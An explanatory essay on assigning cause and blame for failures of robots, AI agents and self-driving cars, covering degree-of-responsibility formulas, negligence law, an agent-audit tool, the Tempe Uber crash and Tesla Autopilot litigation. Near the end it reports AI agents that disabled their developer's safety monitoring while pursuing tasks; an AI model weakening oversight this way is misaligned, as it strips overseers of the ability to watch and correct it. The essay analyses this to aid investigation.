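In Case A, the collision already depended on each sensor's miss, so k = 0 and each miss has degree 1. In Case B, fixing the camera would have prevented the collision only if someone had also fixed the brakes. That is one other change, so the camera's miss has degree 1/2, and so does the lidar's. The brake failure also has degree 1/2, because the collision would have depended on it if one sensor had worked.

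| | Camera's miss | Lidar's miss | Brake failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 1 | Did not occur | 2 |
| Case B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

Each degree measures how close the outcome came to depending on a factor, not that factor's share of the responsibility. The degrees total more than 1, so a manager who billed each party for its degree would collect twice the cost of the damage in Case A and one and a half times the cost in Case B. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, each voter has degree 1/6 if the candidate wins 11–0, because five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority has degree 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

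Equal degrees of responsibility can hide an important difference. Preventing the collision in Case B required repairing the brakes and either one of the two sensors. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism with three players who are related in the same way and each get a degree of 1/2. Shapley values would give the brakes 2/3 of the credit and each sensor 1/6.

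The degree of responsibility also doesn't reflect how much each party contributed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so both people have degree 1 by their definition. Their paper gives 1/2, apparently by mistake. They propose weighting the variables to distinguish the two people, but the weighted formula also gives both 1, because nothing else has to change for either load to be decisive.

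With preemption, the degree of responsibility depends on which imagined situations the modeller allows. The first robot arm gets 1 if we may imagine the second arm setting off but never pushing the box. If we reject that as unrealistic, we have to imagine that the second arm never set off, which counts as a change, so the first arm gets 1/2.

The degree is more useful for finding parts without a backup. When both sensors detect a box and the cart stops normally, the brakes have degree 1 for the stop and each sensor has degree 1/2. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure qualitatively matches people's judgments. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, adds that people may also consider how many different changes would make a factor decisive. By that standard, the brakes in Case B would rank above the sensors,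 because fixing either sensor would have made the brakes decisive.

### What the party believed

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known, but people have to act before they know them all. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that a person considered possible before acting:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in it).

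Suppose a supervisor skips an inspection that would certainly have caught a brake fault. The cart's sensors work and it is bound to meet a box, so whether it crashes depends only on its brakes. Skipping the inspection has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the crash if the brakes are faulty, and 0 if they are sound, since then there is no crash.

| Chance of a fault, as the supervisor saw it | Calculation | Degree of blame |
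|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 | 0.40 |

The crash is the same in both rows, and so is the supervisor's degree of responsibility for it.

The calculation does not determine whose estimate to use. The supervisor may have believed the chance was 2% only because they had never opened a log that showed faults in 40 of the last 100 carts. Their blame would then be 0.02 based on what they believed and 0.40 based on what they should have believed. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 based on their actual beliefs, so a lawyer for the patient's family would argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

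If we use the supervisor's beliefs after the event, the degree of blame becomes 1, because once the cart has crashed with working sensors, the supervisor knows that the brakes failed. Halpern notes that different legal theories have used each of these sets of beliefs. Beliefs formed afterwards are the worst choice for judging the decision to skip the inspection, because they give the same result for a careful supervisor and a reckless one.

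Oddly, under the formula, knowing about an extra danger can reduce a person's blame for skipping an inspection. Suppose the supervisor put the chance of a brake fault at 40% and also knew that both sensors were blind. Inspecting the brakes would no longer have been enough to prevent the crash, so the supervisor's degree of responsibility if the brakes were faulty drops to 1/2, and the degree of blame for skipping the inspection halves to 0.20. But the supervisor would have a degree of blame of 1 for sending out a blind cart, so an investigator has to choose carefully which act to assess.

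Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions and the person's alternatives, so a saboteur and a lazy supervisor with the same beliefs would get the same degree of blame. The formula also leaves out how long the inspection would have taken and how badly a crash could hurt someone. A blame of 0.02 might be forgivable if the inspection takes a day and the cart carries pillows, but not if it takes ten seconds and the cart carries acid.

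### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Under negligence law, a person is responsible only if they had a duty, they failed to meet it, the failure contributed to the outcome, and harm resulted. Showing that someone contributed to the outcome doesn't establish that they had a duty or failed to meet it, as the examples of three people involved in Case A show.

| Person | Duty | Breach? | Did their conduct matter? |
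|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher, who sent the cart down aisle 3 | Use only open aisles | No | Yes, because without the trip there was no collision |
| Cleaner, who left dust on the lens | Clean the lens before each shift | Yes | Yes, because a clean camera would have detected the box |
| Mechanic, who skipped the brake inspection | Inspect the brakes weekly | Yes | No, because the brakes worked |

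The dispatcher and the cleaner both have degree 1, so the causal analysis doesn't distinguish between them. If causal involvement were enough for culpability, the dispatcher would be as culpable as the cleaner, and so would the customer who ordered the delivery. A breach isn't enough either. The mechanic committed one, which gives the manager good reason to speak to the mechanic, but it didn't cause this collision.

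The causation question should be about the breach, not just the person. Suppose a driver takes a cart out at 1.2 metres per second where the limit is 1.0, and hits a box. The collision would not have happened without the trip, but to judge the effect of the speeding, we should compare it with the same trip at a lawful speed. If the cart would have hit the box just as hard at 1.0, the speeding made no difference.

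In Case B, whoever neglected the brakes can argue that the blind sensors would have caused the collision anyway, and whoever neglected the sensors can make the same argument about the brakes. Neither argument works under the NESS test, a legal test of causation that Wright (1985) developed in *Causation in Tort Law* from the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm but would not have been sufficient without it. The brake failure is a cause because it was sufficient by itself. The camera's miss and the lidar's miss are both causes because they were sufficient together and neither was sufficient alone.

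Halpern objects that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright replies that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern answers that this condition adds nothing to sufficiency, because she dies either way. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that structural equations can define sufficiency, because Wright's causal laws, like the equations, run only from conditions to results. In Halpern's own model, adding a variable for whether Pamela was alive when the poison took effect rules out Claire as a cause, much as P2 ruled out the second robot arm.

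Wright's later article, *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, criticises scholars who fail to separate duty, causal contribution and the extent of legal responsibility. Courts may also limit liability on policy grounds. CALI's legal casebook *Negligence* treats the but-for question as factual and the question of whether to limit liability, known as proximate cause, as normative.

### Audita: from a signed log to a verdict

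Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, built a program that works in four stages to answer these questions for teams of AI agents and robots.

1. **Signed records.** Every message carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect that the author commits to producing. At intervals, the system publishes a digital fingerprint of the latest batch, so nobody can alter or delete an old entry without leaving evidence.
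2. **Did the effect arrive?** The program checks whether each command's promised effect occurred and carried through to the outcome. If someone halted a robot before it obeyed a dangerous command, that command gets degree 0.
3. **Graded causes.** The program applies Halpern's 2015 definition to the remaining commands and to required actions that nobody took, and calculates each one's degree of responsibility. The program then reruns the incident without each proposed cause and discards any whose removal doesn't reduce the risk enough.
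4. **The duty test.** The program compares each party's own messages, and the inputs it had, with duties that someone registered beforehand. For example, an agent that combines other agents' answers must follow the declared rule for combining them.

Audita reports the duty, breach, degree of responsibility and harm separately, so it can show when a party breached a duty without affecting the outcome. It counts a party as culpable only if that party breached a duty and its degree of responsibility is above 0. Du and Chen intend the result as evidence for people and courts to weigh, and don't claim that it divides legal liability.

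They first tested it on teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, with some planted faults. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the answers, and a verifier. The responsibility error measures how far the reported degrees of responsibility are from the correct ones, and a perfect score is 0.

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
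| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, causes only | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties, allowed to see the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita did better than changing one step at a time only when it used its duty test. In 95% to 98% of the failures, the correct answer was that a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator had a duty that, if fulfilled, would have prevented the failure. A judge that names only one of them gives an incomplete answer in these cases.

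Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated robot incidents that draws on 42 public accident records. Lower scores are better, and Audita scored 0.000 on all five main kinds of incident. With causes only, it averaged 0.367, worse than the 0.303 of the best language-model judges.

In 300 accidents that nobody had caused, Audita named no one, but the judges named someone in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The judges used Qwen2.5-72B, an old model, and newer models may answer "NONE" more often. In each of another 74 incidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because a supervisor had not ordered a required halt. Every command issued was within the rules. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the supervisor.

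### Making an innocent party a cause

Signatures prevent forgery but can't stop an insider from framing someone. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. With signatures, the forgeries had no effect on the result. But an insider with a valid signature can frame a colleague without forging anything. The insider can wait for an ordinary message from the colleague, issue a harmful command only when it appears, and cite the message as the reason. The message really is a but-for cause of the harm, which wouldn't have happened without it.

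In a subtler method, the insider's own act is not among the causes of the harm. Suppose the victim is about to send a cart down a corridor where it will hit something, even though the route follows every rule. The insider was due to send another cart that would have caused the same collision, but holds it back.

| | Insider sends the other cart | Insider holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Victim sends its cart | Collision | Collision |
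| Victim keeps its cart | Collision | No collision |

If the insider had followed the plan, the collision would have happened whatever the victim did. By holding the other cart back, the insider causes the collision to depend on the victim alone, but doesn't cause the collision itself, which would have happened anyway.

Du and Chen tried both attack methods across 600 incidents, and the victim's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time. Audita never found the victim culpable, because the victim had breached no duty. It also compared the insider's behaviour with a declared standard, and reran the incident to show that the victim would not have been decisive if the insider had followed that standard. The attacks came from the same theory as the defence, so the result shows that the program works as designed, but it doesn't show that the program would resist attacks based on a different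 theory.

An investigator who used only the but-for test would blame the victim in all 600 incidents, even though every counterfactual in the report would be true. Applying the duty test as well keeps the investigator from blaming the victim.

### How much of Audita's advantage is built in

Du and Chen calculated the correct answers with the same formula for responsibility and the same registered duties that Audita uses. They wrote separate code for the benchmark's causal calculations, and comparing the two programs exposed a bug. A score of 0.000 is therefore good evidence that Audita computes what it should, but it doesn't show that a court, an engineer or an injured worker would agree with the result. Methods that ignore duties were certain to lose points wherever the correct answer depended on duties.

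The comparison with Shapley values is less one-sided. Shapley values had a lower error than Audita on the smallest model tested (0.041 versus 0.111), but Audita did better on the two larger models. Audita also showed no clear gain on Who&When, whose old logs can't be rerun. A reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of those runs, while the judges did so in 41.3% to 51.1%.

When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the duty standard, findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They rightly conclude that a verdict must state its standard, but this is not enough, because a company that registers few duties for its own agents will rarely be in breach. The injured party also needs a chance to challenge the list of duties.

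The definition of culpability is also looser than the legal one, because the breach and the cause can be different acts. Suppose the dispatcher in Case A also forgot to log the trip, which was a registered duty. The dispatcher would then count as culpable, with a breach and a degree of 1, although the missing log entry had nothing to do with the collision. Requiring a rerun in which the party complies with the duty would fix this. Audita already does this for omissions by inserting the action the duty required, but for commands it usually just removes the message.

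All the evidence comes from simulations and software agents. The verdicts also cover only influence recorded in the log. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not shift it to anyone else.

### When nobody seems responsible

An AI agent can follow every rule, reason consistently and still reach a wrong answer that injures someone. In such a case, Audita would identify the cause but find nobody culpable. Du and Chen prove that no test of duty based only on the record could clear everyone who complied and still catch every harmful error, because someone can comply and still make an honest mistake that causes harm.

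Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would make this problem common. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. Control requires being able to predict the machine's behaviour.
3. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't, even in principle, predict its behaviour.
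4. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible, and traditional ideas of responsibility offer nobody else.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face the gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. If a weapon chooses its own targets and does something that would be a war crime, its programmers and commanders may not have controlled the choice, and the weapon can't suffer punishment.

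The degree of blame exposes a weakness in the second step. Being unable to predict a particular failure is a poor excuse when the overall risk is predictable. The supervisor who skipped the inspection could not predict whether this cart's brakes would fail, but still had a degree of blame of 0.40, because the risk was known. Suppose a company knows that its agent does serious damage in one run out of 50, independently of the other runs. It can't predict which runs will go wrong, but if it deploys the agent for 100 runs, the chance of at least one damaging run is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

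This narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it, because some failures could not reasonably have been foreseen by anyone, and sometimes people get hurt even though everyone took sensible precautions. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) surveys the replies. Deflationists hold that existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. Tigard emphasises forward-looking responsibility for correcting what went wrong. Goetze argues that people can bear vicarious responsibility for a machine because they are morally entangled with what it does. Danaher examines the retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but find no suitable target. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) concludes that no solution to the moral problem has won enough agreement to settle it.

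These replies partly concern different things, since somebody can owe an explanation, a repair or compensation without deserving punishment. An investigator who finds causes but no breach should say so instead of blaming whoever seems most at fault. The report can still name the people who are now able to prevent a repeat. Once they know about the risk, a second failure will be harder to excuse.

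### Harms that no single step caused

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it is ineffective. Suppose 100 agents each send one request per second to a stock database that fails above 60 requests per second. Each agent keeps to its limit of one and nobody breaches a duty, but together the agents bring the database down. Removing any one agent would still leave 99 requests per second, so no agent is a but-for cause. For one agent to be decisive, 39 others would have to stop, which gives each agent a degree of responsibility of 1/40.

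A useful explanation here identifies who was responsible for the total number of requests. If one company set all the limits, its decision has a degree of responsibility of 1, because a limit of one request every two seconds would have kept the database running. The analysis needs a variable for that decision, but a log of the agents' messages might not record it.

There may be no such company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes failures that emerge from interactions between agents and fall outside any single organisation's controls. An organisation that runs every agent can change the whole system, but organisations that share a platform depend on agreed rules, and the open internet may have no central authority. If the 100 agents had 100 owners and the database had no operator with the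 power to limit them, nobody would have a duty to prevent the failure, even though it would have causes. A recommendation to create that duty would then be more useful than 100 findings of 1/40.

Gradual harms are harder still, because there may be no moment at which the harm occurs. Audita excludes them. A threshold makes the calculation possible but can make the result arbitrary. Suppose a software team makes 100 small changes, and each one adds a second to a cart's delivery time. If the complaint is that deliveries take more than 95 seconds longer than before, each change's degree of responsibility is 1/5, but if the threshold is 60 seconds, it is 1/40. Each change added one second in either case, so investigators should report that figure and ask whether anyone had the job of watching the total.

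## How accident investigators and courts use causes

When a vehicle kills someone in the United States, an investigator looks for the cause, a prosecutor decides whether anyone committed a crime, and a jury may decide who pays. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates major transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. FindLaw's *§ 49.831.4 Nature of investigation* states that NTSB investigations do not determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity".

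The U.S. Code bars lawyers from using any part of a Board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a court threw out both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* defines the barred report as the one that contains the Board's determinations, including the probable cause. Lawyers can still use the investigators' separate factual reports. A jury may therefore see the same speeds and sensor records as the Board, but it must decide the cause itself.

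The NTSB also puts safety recommendations ahead of the probable cause. In its guidance for companies that take part in an investigation, it calls the recommendations its most important product and adds that they may address problems not directly connected to the probable cause.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

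| Seconds before impact | System's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
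| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Someone crossing at a walking pace therefore kept reappearing as a new object with no history of movement. The software also was not built to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

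The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when this wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

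Under the but-for test, the one-second wait did not cause the collision, though it did make the impact faster. When the wait began, the braking that Uber allowed was already too weak to stop the car in time. The system could increase its braking only gradually, by 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7 metres per second squared. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately under those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the wait and let the braking build up four times as fast. With both changes and the same maximum, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. The wait's effect on speed matters because pedestrians are more likely to survive slower impacts.

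Other changes could have prevented the collision altogether:

| Change | Evidence | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | NTSB analysis of sight lines and braking | 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or soften it |
| Volvo's own emergency braking stays on | Volvo simulation with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked | No collision in 17; impact below 10 mph in 3 |
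| The car runs Uber's software from September 2018 | Uber simulation | Braking starts more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and no collision |

Uber had switched off Volvo's braking during self-driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber fixed both problems after the crash. The simulations should be treated with some caution because each company ran its own, and Volvo's assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the crash on a track with a standard Volvo of the same model, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

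The crash therefore resembles Case A, where fixing either sensor would have stopped the cart. An attentive operator or working Volvo brakes would probably have prevented it. The Board still had to state a probable cause, and it chose the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by her phone. The phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

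The Board listed these contributing factors:

- Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The Board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg, who had taken drugs that can impair judgment, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department did not adequately oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

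The counterfactuals alone can't explain why the phone ranks above the disabled brakes, because they support the brakes as a cause at least as well. Watching television at the wheel was abnormal and against company rules, which makes it stand out as a cause. But none of the Board's six recommendations told operators to put their phones away, which Uber's rules already required. Two went to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle departments and one to Uber.

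### What the prosecutors decided

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March, County Attorney Polk (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable but gave no reasons. She also recommended an expert analysis of the video to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

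The case went back to the local office once Uber was out of it. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor at that hearing told the judge the operator had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The defence also disputed what she had been looking at, saying it was a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

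Much of the disagreement about Uber's role comes from the choice of foil. The arguments imply the foils, though no one stated them in these words.

| Who | Implied foil | Cause it brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | An attentive operator in the same car | The operator's distraction |
| Defence lawyer | The same trip with a second employee | Uber's decision to use one operator |
| NTSB, in its recommendations | A test programme with more safeguards | Weak controls at Uber, in Arizona and in federal policy |

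Comparing the operator with an attentive one holds the car, its software and Uber's policies fixed, so none of them can explain the difference. That comparison is reasonable for a charge of negligence, which depends on what a careful person in her position would have done. Uber's decisions may also have helped cause the death, and neither the guilty plea nor Polk's letter rules that out. A prosecutor can decline to charge a company for several reasons, such as weak evidence of a crime, without denying that its conduct mattered.

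The Board itself answered more than one question. Its probable cause fits the prosecutor's foil, while its recommendations fit a foil in which Uber and the regulators had acted differently. Readers who see only the probable cause miss the second answer. LAist, for instance, reported that the Board had found the operator's inattention was the "main cause" of the crash.

### Leveson's objection to root causes

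Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks investigators should stop looking for a root cause. Course slides on her method, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, call the temptation to find one "root cause seduction". Finding a single cause gives people an illusion of control. They usually settle on an operator's error or a broken part and fix it, but leave alone the management decisions that produced it, so the same kind of accident happens again. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, a summary of the method, also warns against naming "a few 'probable causes'", which is close to what the NTSB does.

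Her slides at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describe a ferry that capsized after leaving the dock with its doors open. One crew member overslept, a deckhand did not close the doors, the bosun did not check them, and the captain was in a hurry to leave. An investigator could call any of these the root cause. Disciplining the deckhand would not change a system in which a captain could leave without knowing whether the doors were shut.

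CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) treats an accident as a failure of control. The investigator first identifies the hazard and the limits that should have controlled it, then maps who or what was supposed to enforce those limits, from the machine up to the regulator. For each of these controllers, the investigator asks what it was supposed to do, what it did, what information it had, and why its behaviour made sense at the time. Finally, the investigator looks for problems across the whole system, such as poor communication or safeguards that weakened over the years.

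Applied to the NTSB's findings about Tempe, part of the result might look like this:

| Controller | Should have controlled | What went wrong | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The safety of tests on public roads | It required no application or safety plan for tests with an operator on board | State policy asked little more of these cars than of ordinary traffic |
| Uber's managers | Operators' attention | They rarely checked the cabin videos and had cut the crew from two to one | A new tablet had simplified note-taking, and smaller crews let Uber run more cars |
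| The operator | The car in an emergency | She was looking down | She had completed the route 73 times, and no one had ever disciplined her |
| The driving system | The car's path and speed | It predicted the crossing too late and gave no useful warning | Its designers discarded tracking history and wanted to avoid braking for false alarms |

The table shows a problem that "the operator was distracted" leaves out. Uber's design relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when one began. The better the system worked on ordinary days, the less reason she had to keep watching the road. Another operator might well have developed the same habit. In occasional video checks between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

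One weakness of CAST is that it doesn't require anyone to test the causes it lists. Volvo could simulate the crash with its brakes switched on, but nobody can rerun the events of 2018 with a better safety culture at Uber, so the Board's plausible claim that poor culture lay behind Uber's other failings rests on judgment. A long list of causes can also make it hard to distinguish a factor whose correction would have prevented the crash from one that merely looks bad in hindsight. A fuller analysis also takes more work, although Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, which summarises Leveson's 2019 handbook, argues that organisations can learn more from studying fewer accidents in greater depth.

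Leveson is right that naming a single probable cause misleads readers, and the Board's recommendations support her. But an investigator who adopts CAST should add a column for evidence that changing each factor would have altered the outcome.

### The Benavides verdict

Juries often have to rank causes, because they must divide the damages among those responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

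McGee settled with the victims' side, and their case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury found that both the car's defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm.

Tesla compared McGee with a driver who watched the road, and argued after the trial that McGee was the sole cause. The victims' lawyers compared the car with a better-designed one, a foil that Tesla wanted to keep from the jury. According to Marquette Law School, their main theories included Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was meant for, and they criticised the name "Autopilot" for exaggerating what the system could do. If either an attentive driver or a car that blocked Autopilot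 on that road would have prevented the crash, then McGee's inattention and Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot are each but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1.

The jury's percentages, 67 for the driver and 33 for the carmaker, add up to 100 because they divide liability for the damages. They aren't evidence that correcting the driver's mistakes would prevent twice as many crashes as fixing the car.

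The percentages don't even determine the final payment. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down what Tesla owes:

| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share of a total of about $129 million. The punitive damages were against Tesla alone and make up more than four-fifths of what it owes. They are meant to punish and deter, so they aren't based on its 33% share.

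The legal result of a crash can also depend on who sues, even though the causes are the same. Marquette Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had sued, the same percentages would have left him with nothing in most states, because their rules deny compensation to someone who bears most of the fault.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Claims Journal, 2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). Their central argument, that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation,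 is not about what caused the crash.

Investigators can use vehicle records to settle some causal questions before a dispute over fault begins. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. This finding is strong evidence against the explanation that Autopilot accelerated the car, but it doesn't settle whether the car should have been designed to reject the driver's command.

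### When the developer can't explain its own agent

After an AI agent misbehaves, the first public account often comes from the company that built it. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. It suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

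Admitting this is more useful than guessing confidently, because "too persistent" could otherwise just be a new name for the behaviour. OpenAI could test whether persistence explains the incidents by rerunning each one with the monitoring no longer in the way of the task. An agent that weakens monitoring only to finish its task should then leave the monitoring alone. If the agents still interfered as often as in unchanged reruns, persistence would be a poor explanation.

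OpenAI is also investigating its own product. Uber supplied much of the data on the Tempe crash and simulated a repair, but the NTSB wrote the findings. An outside investigator would need similar access to OpenAI's records, and preferably the ability to rerun the agents. Without that access, readers depend on which incidents OpenAI chooses to publish and which comparisons it chooses to make.

### When a court can presume the cause

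An injured person has even less access than an outside investigator, and may be unable to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) changes the rules of proof for such cases. It explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older products.

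The person claiming compensation normally still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Article 10 eases this burden in several situations. The one most relevant to AI requires a court to presume the defect, the causal link or both when two conditions hold:

1. Even after the defendant has disclosed evidence, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
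2. The claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, depending on which of them is in dispute.

The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, give the example of a causal link that someone could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. But complexity alone is not enough. Suppose one of the warehouse carts, now run by a neural network, hits a worker, who can't show which part of the network failed. Evidence that the cart repeatedly hit clearly visible obstacles in tests might persuade a court that a defect probably caused the injury. The manufacturer could then rebut the presumption, perhaps with a log showing that someone had disabled the brakes.

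Under a separate rule in Article 10, if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it. The court therefore uses a general causal claim to decide a particular case, even though this collision may have happened because a worker pushed the cart. The manufacturer can try to prove that the worker caused it, but the presumption stands if the evidence has disappeared.

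Courts have good reason to use presumptions about causes, because they have to decide a case even when nobody can find out exactly what happened, and the manufacturer is usually in a better position to investigate. A presumption determines who loses when the evidence doesn't establish the cause. An engineer who reads that a court held a defect responsible should therefore check whether the claimant proved the causal link or the court presumed it. If the court presumed it, the judgment is a reason to investigate the product but not a diagnosis of its fault.

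The directive also handles shared causes differently from the Florida jury. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability does not shrink because someone other than the victim also helped cause the damage. If a case like Benavides arose under these rules, an injured bystander could recover full compensation from the manufacturer of a defective car, even if a distracted driver was also to blame. National law would determine whether the manufacturer could recover part of it from the driver. A court could still reduce the compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage.

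Under these rules, individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. The directive could apply if the file-sorting agent deleted someone's family photographs, but a company whose accounts it deleted would have to rely on its contract or on other national law, and might have to prove the cause without these presumptions.

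## Explaining a failure to people and checking that it helps

Different listeners need different causes, and some need other information as well. A finding that settles a lawsuit may not help the person standing beside a stopped cart, who wants to know what to do next. Arnold and colleagues argue that explaining a social robot's action often involves saying what caused it, what the robot was trying to do, and which norms applied.

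### One collision, three explanations

In Case A, the brakes worked, but dust on the lens hid the box from the camera and the box's black surface hid it from the lidar.

A bystander who has to get the cart moving needs a cause they can act on, an instruction, and some warning of what the cart will do next:

> The cart hit the box because dust on its camera lens hid the box. Please move the box, wipe the lens with a dry cloth and press the green button. The cart will then reverse one metre and continue its delivery.

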